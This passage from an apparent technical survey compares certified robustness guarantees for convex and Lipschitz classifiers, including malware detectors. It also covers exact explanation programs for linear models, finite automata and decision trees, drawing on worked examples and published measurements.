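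Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, take this objection further. An altered photograph must still look right to a person, but nobody looks at a program's bytes, so attackers have no reason to keep their changes small as long as the program still works. Researchers still pursue distance-based protection for malware. For instance, *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of randomized smoothing.

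Gimenez and colleagues limit the kind of change instead of its size. They chose 40 features that an attacker without the source code can easily raise but not lower, such as the number of sections in the file. If the detector is monotone in these features, adding material cannot change its verdict from "malware" to "harmless". This guarantee is also one-sided, and their definition of robustness covers only that change of verdict. A file classified as harmless keeps that label if these features decrease, but a developer who adds an innocent library may get the program flagged.

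Detection was much worse with the guarantee. Gimenez and colleagues measured how well each detector ranked malicious files above harmless ones, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. With the 40 features, a monotone ensemble of decision trees scored 76.2%, and the same kind of ensemble without the restriction scored 92.3%. None of the eight attacks they tried got past the monotone ensemble, but those attacks also failed on 99% of files against the unrestricted one. The guarantee therefore added little resistance to those attacks, though it also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

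### Which classes a convex score can separate

Without a feature map, the inputs that a convex score rejects form a convex set, so every point on the straight line between two rejected inputs is also rejected. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove the converse, that a convex score can separate two classes perfectly if some closed convex set contains all of the uncertified class and none of the certified one.

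Whether a convex score can separate the two classes can depend on which class we want to certify. Suppose the harmless files form a cluster and the malware surrounds it in a ring. A disc around the cluster is convex, so a convex score can flag the ring and certify the flagged files. To certify the harmless files instead, we would need a convex set that contains the whole ring but not the cluster inside it, and no such set exists.

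A feature map can remove this obstacle. Pfrommer and colleagues use $\varphi(x) = (x, |x|)$, which adds the absolute value of each feature to the input. In the larger space, a flat surface separates the ring from the cluster, so either class can be the certified one. But the map has a Lipschitz constant of up to 2 for the $\ell_1$ distance, which can halve the radii.

Images have so many features that a map may be unnecessary in principle. A convex score can fit a training set perfectly if no image in the certified class is a weighted average of images in the other class. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to rebuild each CIFAR-10 cat as a weighted average of the 5,000 dogs, and each dog from the cats, and always failed by a wide margin. So some convex score classifies all the training images correctly, whichever of the two classes is certified.

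They also prove that randomly scattered points become separable in this way as the number of features grows. For $M$ points in one class and $N$ in the other, each with $d$ independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1, the probability is at least

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{M!\,N!}{(M+N)!}\Big)^d,$$

and it is 1 once $d \ge M + N$. The bound is the same in both directions. It says almost nothing at the size of the cats-and-dogs data, though. With 5,000 points in each class, the fraction is smaller than $10^{-3000}$, while each image has only 3,072 features. For real pictures, the evidence is the failed attempts to rebuild them.

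Training did not find the perfect score. Without the feature map, the network that certifies cats was right on 73.4% of the training images and 57.3% of the test images, while the network that certifies dogs reached 77.2% and 63.9%. With the feature map, certifying cats and certifying dogs worked about equally well. In a sweep over all 90 ordered pairs of handwritten digits, the typical radius was also similar whichever digit of a pair got the certificates, except for a few pairs such as 1 and 9.

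### A second network with the labels swapped

Two networks could together provide certificates for both classes. One would flag malware and certify the files it flags, while the other, trained with the labels swapped, would do the same for harmless files. Pfrommer and colleagues do not analyse such a pair, but its guarantees follow from their theorem for a single network.

Neither network certifies that a file it leaves unflagged or uncleared will stay that way. If a file is flagged but not cleared, the flagging network will keep flagging it within the safe radius $r_M$, but the clearing network may begin to clear it after a much smaller change. For example, the flagging score could remain $x^2 - 1$ and the clearing score could be $|x - 2| - 1.5$, which is also convex and clears every $x$ below 0.5 or above 3.5.

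| Input | Flagged as malware | Cleared as harmless | What the certificates guarantee nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 3$ | yes, radius 1.33 | no | still flagged, but also cleared beyond 3.5 |
| $x = -0.9$ | no | yes, radius 1.4 | still cleared, but also flagged below −1 |
| $x = -2$ | yes, radius 0.75 | yes, radius 2.5 | both, within 0.75 |
| $x = 0.75$ | no | no | nothing |

If the system answers only when exactly one network responds and abstains otherwise, a change smaller than $r_M$ can turn "malware" into an abstention but never into "harmless". Likewise, a sufficiently small change can turn "harmless" into an abstention but never into "malware". Both classes get the same guarantee, but it is weaker than a robustness certificate, which guarantees that the decision stays the same. An attacker can still make the system abstain on malware, so the protection depends on how those files are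 handled afterward.

Suppose instead that the system must always answer, even when both networks respond or neither does. If it calls a file malware in the first case and harmless in the second, its answer always matches the flagging network's, and the clearing network has no effect. The opposite choice makes the flagging network redundant. If the system answers "malware" in both cases, flagged files keep their full certificates, but cleared files have none, since a small change may cause the flagging network to respond too. At $x = -0.9$, a move of slightly more than 0.1 changes the answer from "harmless" to "malware", even though the clearing network's radius is 1.4. If the system answers "harmless" in both cases, cleared files keep their full certificates and flagged files have none. Under each of these rules, the two tangents certify the final decision for at most one class.

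Predicting the class with the higher convex score yields no tractable certificate either, because, as Pfrommer and colleagues note, the difference between two convex scores is in general neither convex nor concave.

If each network responds to some inputs, better training cannot remove all the unclear ones, which get both answers or neither. Suppose a flagged file changes gradually into a cleared one. At the first point where its flagging score reaches zero, the file is no longer flagged. If it is not cleared there either, neither network responds. If it is cleared, its clearing score is positive. Because scores change continuously, the clearing score was also positive just before that point, when the file was still flagged, so both networks responded.

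Without a feature map, the inputs on which the two networks disagree usually fill more than a thin boundary. The files that the first network does not flag form a convex set, and so do the files that the second does not clear. If the networks agreed everywhere except on a boundary, the regions on both sides of it would be convex, so the boundary would have to be flat and the pair could do no more than a linear classifier.

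In *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020) developed a statistical method related to this pair. For each class, they learn the largest region that contains few inputs from other classes, and they abstain on inputs outside every region. Where regions overlap, they assign the label that comes first in a fixed order. They prove that if the permitted error rate is $\varepsilon$, at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of inputs falls in the overlaps.

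Abstentions can be far more common. In one of their examples, $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and belongs to class 1 with probability $x$. The best regions for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ then cover a share $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of inputs, so a system that may err on 1% of inputs must abstain on 80%. Their guarantees also concern inputs drawn at random, whereas an attacker may deliberately steer a malicious file into an overlap that random files almost never enter.

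### Bounding one score from above

A single convex score could certify both classes if we had an upper bound on it as well as the tangent's lower bound. For some distances, an upper bound is practical to compute. A convex function on a region with flat sides is highest at one of the corners. The inputs within an $\ell_1$ distance $r$ of $x$ form such a region with only $2n$ corners, each reached by changing one of the $n$ features by $r$ in one direction. If the score is zero or below at every corner, no change of that size can turn the rejection into an acceptance. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, this takes 1,568 runs of the network for each radius tested, which is much slower than using a tangent but feasible.

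Checking every corner of the region is impractical when distance means the largest change to any one feature, because the region is then a box with $2^n$ corners for $n$ features. In general, no polynomial-time method can replace this check unless P equals NP. Suppose a manager splits people into two teams, with $x_i$ equal to 0 or 1 depending on person $i$'s team, and has a list of pairs to separate. The number of separated pairs is the sum of $|x_i - x_j|$ over the list, which is convex, and a small ReLU network can compute it. Certifying a rejection at the centre of the box would require finding the split that separates the most listed pairs, which is the maximum-cut problem.

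If the whole score $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning it can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $|g(x)|/L$ is a safe radius for both acceptances and rejections. This holds for any distance for which the constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such designs, reports that computing the radius takes one forward run of the model. Networks built from standard layers, other than attention layers, always have a Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown, so designers build layers that make it known. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), for example, each of $D$ layers shrinks distances to at most a fraction $\lambda$ of their previous size, so the $D$ layers together shrink them to at most $\lambda^D$ of their original size.

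Because $L$ reflects the steepest slope anywhere, the certified radius can be much smaller than the distance to the boundary. For $x^2 - 1$ between −3 and 3, $L$ is 6. The rejection at 0 gets a radius of 0.17, although the boundary is 1 away. The acceptance at 1.5 gets 0.21, half the radius the tangent gives.

Limits on how fast the score's slope can change also give upper bounds. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses them to find a distance within which some change provably flips the decision. The same limits could also certify rejections. For example, the slope of $x^2 - 1$ is 0 at $x = 0$ and changes by 2 per unit, so the score at distance $r$ from 0 is at most $-1 + r^2$, which gives the exact radius of 1. ReLU networks have kinks where the slope jumps, so they would need a smoother function in place of ReLU.

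*Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2023) drops the requirement that the score be convex. It writes the score as the smallest of several convex functions, each the largest of several linear functions, and proves that every ReLU network can be written this way. Finding the lowest score near an input then becomes a convex problem that standard software solves exactly. The paper tests this on images of 3s and 8s but certifies only the 3s. With 15 convex functions of 15 linear pieces each, checking one image at one radius took 0.48 seconds, compared with 3.67 seconds for α,β-CROWN on an ordinary network of similar accuracy.

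In principle, Anderson and colleagues' theorem also covers the 8s. The negated score is also a ReLU network, so it is the smallest of several convex functions, and the same software could certify rejections with it. But the direct way of rewriting the negated score turns 15 convex functions into $15^{15}$, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$. A particular network may have a much shorter form, and they list more efficient conversions of ordinary networks as future work.

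## What runs of exact explanation programs show

Several research groups have run programs that compute guaranteed reasons, and measured the length of the reasons for real decisions and the time taken to find them. Worst-case proofs do not provide either measurement. The simplest model the groups tested is a linear one that may abstain.

### Two thresholds

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* describes MINABRO, a program that finds a shortest sufficient reason for each answer of a linear classifier. The classifier computes a score $s(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, accepts if the score is above $t_+$, rejects if it is below $t_-$, and abstains in between. Each feature $j$ ranges from $l_j$ to $u_j$.

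A reason for an acceptance must keep the score above $t_+$ whatever the other features are. MINABRO starts from the lowest score the model can give, with every feature at its worst value for acceptance. Fixing feature $j$ at its actual value raises this lowest score by

$$\delta_j^+ = w_j x_j - \min(w_j l_j,\, w_j u_j).$$

The program sorts the features by this gain and fixes them, largest gain first, until the lowest score passes $t_+$. No smaller set can work, because no $k$ features have a larger total gain than the top $k$. Sorting is the slowest step, so the running time grows roughly as $n \log n$ for $n$ features.

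For a rejection, every step runs in the opposite direction. The program starts from the highest possible score. Fixing feature $j$ lowers that score by

$$\delta_j^- = \max(w_j l_j,\, w_j u_j) - w_j x_j,$$

and the program fixes the features with the largest reductions until the highest score falls below $t_-$.

Suppose the score is $4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$ with yes-or-no features, and the model accepts above 6 and rejects below 4. For the all-true input, fixing $x_1$ raises the lowest possible score from 0 to 4, and also fixing $x_2$ raises it to 7. For the all-false input, fixing the same two features lowers the highest possible score from 10 to 6 and then to 3. In both cases, the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are enough to guarantee the decision, so they form a reason for it.

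The method treats acceptances and rejections alike, but the reasons for them can still differ in length. If a candidate needs seven of nine votes to win, seven votes in favour are enough to explain a win, and three against are enough to explain a loss.

### Why an abstention is different

Let $L(S)$ and $U(S)$ be the lowest and highest scores when the features in $S$ keep their values. An acceptance needs only $L(S) > t_+$, and a rejection needs only $U(S) < t_-$. An abstention needs both $L(S) \ge t_-$ and $U(S) \le t_+$. Subtracting one from the other gives

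$$U(S) - L(S) = \sum_{j \notin S} |w_j|\,(u_j - l_j) \;\le\; t_+ - t_-.$$

Together, the features left out of the reason can therefore move the score by no more than the distance between the thresholds. Acceptances and rejections have no such limit, since a score far above $t_+$ can fall a long way without changing the answer.

In the example, an input with only $x_1$ true scores 4, so the model abstains. A reason for this abstention must include $x_1$ and $x_2$. It can leave out $x_3$ or $x_4$, but not both, because together they can move the score by 3 and the abstention band is 2 wide. The reason therefore needs three facts, one more than for either decision above.

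With yes-or-no features, a shortest reason for an abstention is still easy to find. Fixing a feature's value either raises the lowest possible score or lowers the highest, never both, so a program can run the acceptance method on one group of features and the rejection method on the other. Fixing a numerical feature at a value between its extremes does both, so the program can't make the two choices separately. If every feature can move the score by the same amount and the band is just wide enough to leave $n-k$ of them free, the contributions of the $k$ fixed features must add up to one exact total, and choosing $k$ numbers from a list to reach a given total is NP-hard.

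MINABRO passes this case to a solver for integer programs. It sets $z_j = 1$ if feature $j$ is in the reason and $z_j = 0$ if not, and solves

$$\min \sum_j z_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\emptyset) + \sum_j z_j\,\delta_j^+ \ge t_-, \qquad U(\emptyset) - \sum_j z_j\,\delta_j^- \le t_+.$$

The problem is hard only when the reason must be as short as possible. Dropping features one at a time still finds a reason with no unnecessary features, because simple addition gives both bounds.

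### Sizes and times for the linear model

The experiments used logistic regression on ten public datasets, with every feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The table gives average sizes in features and average times in milliseconds. "Decisions" covers acceptances and rejections together.

| Dataset | Features | Abstentions | Size, decisions | Size, abstentions | Time, decisions | Time, abstentions |
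|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 4 | 242 of 412 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Vertebral column | 6 | 35 of 93 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Pima Indians | 8 | 3 of 231 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 38 of 90 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Credit card | 29 | 9 of 2,563 | 15.8 | 17.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 34 of 171 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Covertype | 54 | 83 of 742 | 20.1 | 43.6 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
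| Spambase | 57 | 942 of 1,381 | 28.2 | 44.0 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Sonar | 60 | 45 of 63 | 42.3 | 39.3 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 784 | 3 of 41 | 253.2 | 533.0 | 23.2 | 167.3 |

Abstentions had longer reasons than other decisions on seven of the ten datasets, which *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* attributes to the two bounds. The most extreme case is the Pima Indians data, where every abstention needed all eight features because the band is only 0.08 wide. The three exceptions are consistent with the theory, because when an accepted input scores barely above $t_+$, the features outside its reason can also hardly vary. Some of the averages are based on very few inputs, with only three abstentions each for the Pima Indians and digits datasets.

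Abstentions also took longer to explain on every dataset, but even for the digits, solving the NP-hard problem took about a sixth of a second. An older program, AbLinRO, guarantees only that nothing in the reason is superfluous, and it took more than a minute per digit. This comparison overstates MINABRO's advantage, though, because AbLinRO calls a general solver once per feature to find bounds that addition would give directly.

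For abstentions on the heart disease data, AbLinRO's reasons average 6.61 features, while MINABRO's, which are supposed to be the shortest possible, average 6.84. These figures can't both be right if the two programs explained the same inputs with the same thresholds.

The averages pool acceptances and rejections, so they don't show whether one takes more features to explain than the other. The thresholds suggest that the two could differ a good deal. For the credit card data, an explanation of an acceptance has to keep the score above 4.47, while an explanation of a rejection has to keep it below −0.01. This dataset is also highly imbalanced, so its average of 15.8 features mostly reflects the more common decision.

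### Words that contain "bb"

A finite automaton reads a word one letter at a time, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) treats each position in the word as a feature. The basic version fixes the word's length, so a position outside the reason may hold any single letter.

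A rejection is explained by showing why the complement automaton accepts the word. If the original automaton is deterministic, meaning that each state and letter lead to at most one next state, the complement needs at most one extra state. Finding one sufficient reason for an acceptance or a rejection then takes time proportional to $a\,m\,n^2$, where $a$ is the number of letters in the alphabet, $m$ the number of states and $n$ the length of the word.

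The reasons for acceptances and rejections can differ greatly in size. For example, if an automaton over the letters a and b accepts every word containing "bb", two neighbouring b's are enough to explain any acceptance, however long the word is.

If the classifier rejects a word of ten a's, a reason for the rejection must rule out "bb" everywhere, so it must fix at least one letter in every neighbouring pair. The pairs at positions 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10 don't overlap, so the reason must fix at least five letters. Five are enough, for example those at the even positions.

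Some reasons for this rejection have six letters, yet none of the six is superfluous. One such reason fixes positions 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9. Freeing any of these would leave two neighbouring positions free, and both could become b. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove a general version of the example for words that must contain a run of a given length. They also state that all the reasons for such a rejection have the same size, but this is true only of the shortest ones.

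The rejection of a word of ten a's has 16 sufficient reasons, of which six contain five letters and ten contain six. The acceptance of a word of ten b's has nine sufficient reasons, one for each pair of neighbouring letters. For words of 100 letters, the acceptance has 99 reasons and the rejection has more than a trillion.

The imbalance depends on the pattern, and a longer pattern can reverse it. If the automaton accepts only words with ten b's in a row, explaining an acceptance takes ten letters. Explaining the rejection of a word of twenty a's takes two, because fixing the tenth and twentieth letters leaves no free run longer than nine.

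The number of letters an explanation needs also depends on whether the word's length is fixed. Cuartas Granada and colleagues consider versions in which a free position may hold a string of letters. Any free position in the word of ten a's could then become "bb", so explaining the rejection takes all ten letters, while explaining the acceptance still takes only two.

### Listing every reason

Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested how quickly a program can list all the explanations of a word, with a limit of ten minutes per run. In one test, 64 automata accepted words that contained at least one of a few short patterns, and the words to explain were 100 to 1,000 letters long. When runs on rejected words timed out, the program had found on average about 52,000 sufficient reasons and 540 contrastive explanations. For accepted words, they publish running times but no counts, though they report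 that the hardest ones had very many contrastive explanations. Both findings agree with the "bb" example, where a rejection has many reasons and an acceptance can be overturned in many ways.

The search order made a large difference. The program can look for sufficient reasons and find contrastive explanations along the way, or do the reverse. When it looked for contrastive explanations first, it found only 254 sufficient reasons and one contrastive explanation for the rejected words it did not finish.

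Mazes give the opposite imbalance. A word is a list of steps, and the automaton accepts it if the path reaches the exit without hitting a wall. In the worked example, a rejected path of 13 steps has eight sufficient reasons. One is the last step alone, because no path of that length ending with a step to the right reaches the exit. The other seven have two steps each. If an accepted path has to end at the exit, its only sufficient reason is the whole path, because changing any step moves the endpoint. The maze experiments cover only rejected paths.

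Cuartas Granada and colleagues report an average of 50 sufficient reasons and 255 contrastive explanations per word across all their tests, with accepted and rejected words combined. These averages probably describe the easier cases, since the average number of sufficient reasons would be much higher if it included many of the rejected words with 50,000 reasons.

Their largest automaton recognises 98 signatures of malicious network traffic and has 30,590 states. It is nondeterministic, so a word can follow several paths and is accepted if any of them ends in an accepting state. Their software could not convert it into a deterministic automaton. For nondeterministic automata, explanations of acceptances and rejections should in theory differ in how much computation they take, as well as in number. A program can show that some fixed letters guarantee rejection by checking that no path fitting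 them ends in an accepting state. Guaranteed acceptance is harder to check because different words may be accepted along different paths, just as different terms of a DNF may cover different inputs. The published running times for this automaton don't separate acceptances from rejections, so they can't confirm the predicted difference in computation.

### Recognising a 1 and ruling it out

Swapping acceptances and rejections in a decision tree takes little computation, so neither decision is harder to explain across the whole family. For one trained tree, though, one decision can still be much harder to explain than the other. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) trained trees to tell handwritten 1s from all other digits and used a SAT solver to find the smallest sufficient reasons. The images have 784 black or white pixels.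 Each figure below is an average over ten images.

| Leaves in the tree | Pixels, acceptances ("a 1") | Pixels, rejections ("not a 1") | Seconds, acceptances | Seconds, rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.0 | 3.6 | 1.24 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 19.0 | 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 300 | 31.2 | 4.4 | 1.60 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 32.1 | 5.2 | 2.43 | 0.34 |
| 500 | 43.6 | 5.8 | 2.61 | 0.50 |

Reasons for acceptances contained about four to eight times as many pixels as reasons for rejections and took four to seven times as long to compute. Arenas and colleagues found that the time grows in proportion to the size of the reason, so the longer reasons largely account for the longer times. With more leaves, accuracy rose only from 98.8% to 99.3%, while the reasons for acceptances more than doubled in length.

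Acceptances probably have longer reasons because a reason for an acceptance must conflict with every path that leads to a "not a 1" leaf, and those paths have to cover nine other digits written in many ways. A few pixels in places where a 1 has no ink can be enough to explain a rejection. The direction of the gap depends on which class the tree accepts, so if the same tree were relabelled to accept everything except 1s, the rejections would have the longer reasons.

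The same pattern appears in an example from PyXAI's *Sufficient Reasons*, a documentation page for an explanation library. The example is a random forest, a set of trees that vote, with three trees and four yes-or-no features. The smallest reason for accepting the all-true input is that $x_1$ and $x_4$ are true. The smallest reason for rejecting an input with only $x_2$ true is that $x_4$ is false. By the conflict lemma, every reason for every acceptance must therefore include $x_4$. The library's ordinary search returned a different, two-feature reason for the same rejection, so the measured size also depends on whether the program looks for a shortest reason.

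### When a reason may have exceptions

Arenas and colleagues also computed reasons that guarantee the decision for at least a given share of the possible inputs, rather than all of them. They trained trees to tell tall rectangles from wide ones in 25-pixel images, and explained three images classified as tall for each tree. For trees with 50 leaves, a full guarantee required 8.3 pixels on average and a 70% guarantee required 4.3. Computing the 70% guarantee took 6 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for the full one.

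Allowing exceptions favours the more common decision. For the trees with 20 and 30 leaves, the smallest reason at the 60% level was empty, so those trees classify at least 60% of all possible images as tall. "Wide" can therefore have an empty reason only at 40% or below. With a full guarantee, neither decision can have an empty reason.

The Anchors method, which samples inputs and accepts rules that are right 95% of the time, has the same weakness. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* found that, on the credit card data, Anchors used an average of 0.19 features to explain decisions and 7.56 to explain the nine abstentions. For the common answer, a rule with no conditions was usually right often enough to be accepted.

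### Studies that pool the two decisions

Most measurements for trees and forests combine acceptances and rejections. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, point out that they could have studied acceptances alone, because swapping the two classes takes little computation. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) makes the same point about forests. This is correct for proofs and algorithms, but the reasons for one tree's acceptances and rejections can still differ in length, as the trees for the digit 1 show.

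Audemard and colleagues ran their programs on 90 datasets and explained up to 100 randomly chosen inputs per tree. When a dataset had more than two classes, they set one class against the rest, as in the trees for the digit 1. If one image in ten were a 1, the pooled average for the 500-leaf tree would be 9.6 pixels, far below the 43.6 for an acceptance and well above the 5.8 for a rejection.

In their results for a dataset of loans, one decision had about $9 \times 10^{30}$ sufficient reasons, but no decision had more than 311 contrastive explanations. In a tree, each contrastive explanation comes from a leaf with the opposite answer. An acceptance can therefore have at most as many contrastive explanations as the tree has rejecting leaves, and a rejection at most as many as it has accepting leaves. The reported counts pool acceptances and rejections, so they combine decisions with different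 limits.

For forests of 100 trees, *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) reports that the slowest explanation took less than 2.3 minutes. The inputs were chosen at random, and the paper does not give separate times for acceptances and rejections.

Pooling probably hides the most in Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026). *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* explains why a record of events satisfies or violates a set of rules about the order of events. In one example, a delivery robot must serve every request and must charge immediately after a low-battery signal. A low-battery signal at the last step is enough by itself to explain a violation, because no charging can follow. A reason for satisfaction has to guarantee all the rules. In theory, reasons for satisfaction should therefore get longer as rules are added, just as the bank with ten requirements needs ten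 facts to justify a loan and two to justify a refusal.

Fionda and colleagues tested 3,422 records from hospital and administrative logs, using rules that a program had learned from the same logs. Their program listed every explanation for 31% of the records within ten seconds of computing time. Sufficient reasons for those records had at most 11 facts, while reasons for the unfinished records had up to 55. The longest reasons may well belong to records that satisfy many rules at once, but the paper reports results by log, not by outcome.
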